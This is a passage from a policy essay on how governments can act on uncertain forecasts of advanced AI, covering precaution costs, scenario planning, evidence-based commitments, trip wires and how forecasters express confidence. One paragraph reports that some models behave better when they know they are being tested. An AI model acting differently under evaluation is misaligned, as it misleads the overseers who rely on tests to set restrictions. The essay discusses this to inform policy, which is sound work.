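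People often argue that governments should assume advanced AI is near, because preparing too little would be much worse than preparing too much. This argument can justify almost any precaution if officials ignore the harm that excessive rules can do. Such rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors, hold back defensive uses of AI and discourage research. This harm is harder to see than the harm from preparing too little. If an unprotected system causes a disaster, everyone will know that the government failed to prevent it, but nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued.

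Scenario planning shares a weakness with robust decision-making, because deciding which scenarios are "plausible" means judging their probability. Governments don't prepare for alien invasions because they consider them too unlikely. Planners who thought the same of a catastrophe caused by AI would leave it out, and the argument about its probability would start again. Planning may also take too long. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they recommend won't be ready if advanced AI arrives within one to four years, as some company leaders expect.

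### Commitments that depend on evidence

People who disagree about how likely an event is may still agree on what to do if it happens. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 2% chance that AI will pass a certain danger test. The sceptic should expect a promise to spend 20 units if it passes to cost only 0.4 units on average. Someone more worried would expect the promise to cost more, but would also think it more valuable. Such promises also come close to meeting Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, because the government could justify its restrictions by pointing to something AI had done.

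Sarma and colleagues suggest that different policies should respond to different evidence. Security measures should depend on what AI systems can do in tests before release, since a system that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Support for workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs and wages, although governments need years to set up the programmes. Support for research should continue regardless. They also propose signs that should make governments reconsider their assumptions, including AI completing software projects that last several weeks or automating more than half of AI research.

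Sarma and colleagues are more cautious about "trip wires" that trigger a fixed response. AI has already passed many milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, including professional exams, and none of them led to a dramatic change in policy. The right threshold is hard to choose in advance, and people often dispute what it means once AI has reached it. Sarma and colleagues therefore want reaching a threshold to prompt a review, with the response left open. This is more flexible, but it gives worried people less assurance, because a government could review the evidence and do nothing.

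Commitments also depend on tests that companies may control and models may recognise. Companies can rewrite their own risk categories, as OpenAI did when it dropped persuasion, and some models behave better when they know they are being tested. Public assessments can also fall behind. The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report needed two updates that year because AI was advancing too fast for an annual report. A commitment is useful only if the warning comes before the catastrophe, so anyone who expects AI to go from harmless to uncontrollable with little warning will want restrictions before a test reveals the danger.

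### Saying how firm an estimate is

Governments that use probabilities could ask forecasters how firm their estimates are. According to *Communicating Uncertainty* in Issues in Science and Technology, experts who sound too sure can give officials false confidence, while those who hedge too much may lose out to people who exaggerate. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend work by Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser, who divide confidence in an estimate into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people differ, and how much new information could change the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of extinction from AI do badly on the first two.

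The third part can affect when a government should act. Suppose two forecasters both give a 3% risk. One expects next year's safety tests to move her to either 10% or 0.1%, while the other expects to stay at 3% whatever the results. A government that trusts the first forecaster has good reason to wait for the results before paying for an expensive measure, if a year's delay is not too dangerous. If it trusts the second, it would expect to learn nothing about the risk by waiting. Waiting may not settle the public argument either, since participants in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk struggled to find near-term questions whose answers would bring the two sides much closer.

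Forecasters could also give a range instead of a single number. *The effects of presenting imprecise probabilities in intelligence forecasts* describes three studies in which people read mock intelligence reports. When a report gave a range rather than a single number, readers noticed the extra uncertainty but seemed less influenced by the written evidence. In one study, they found ranges more useful for decisions when the probability was high and single numbers more useful when it was low. Most estimates of extinction from AI are low, so officials may prefer a single number even when forecasters' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred.
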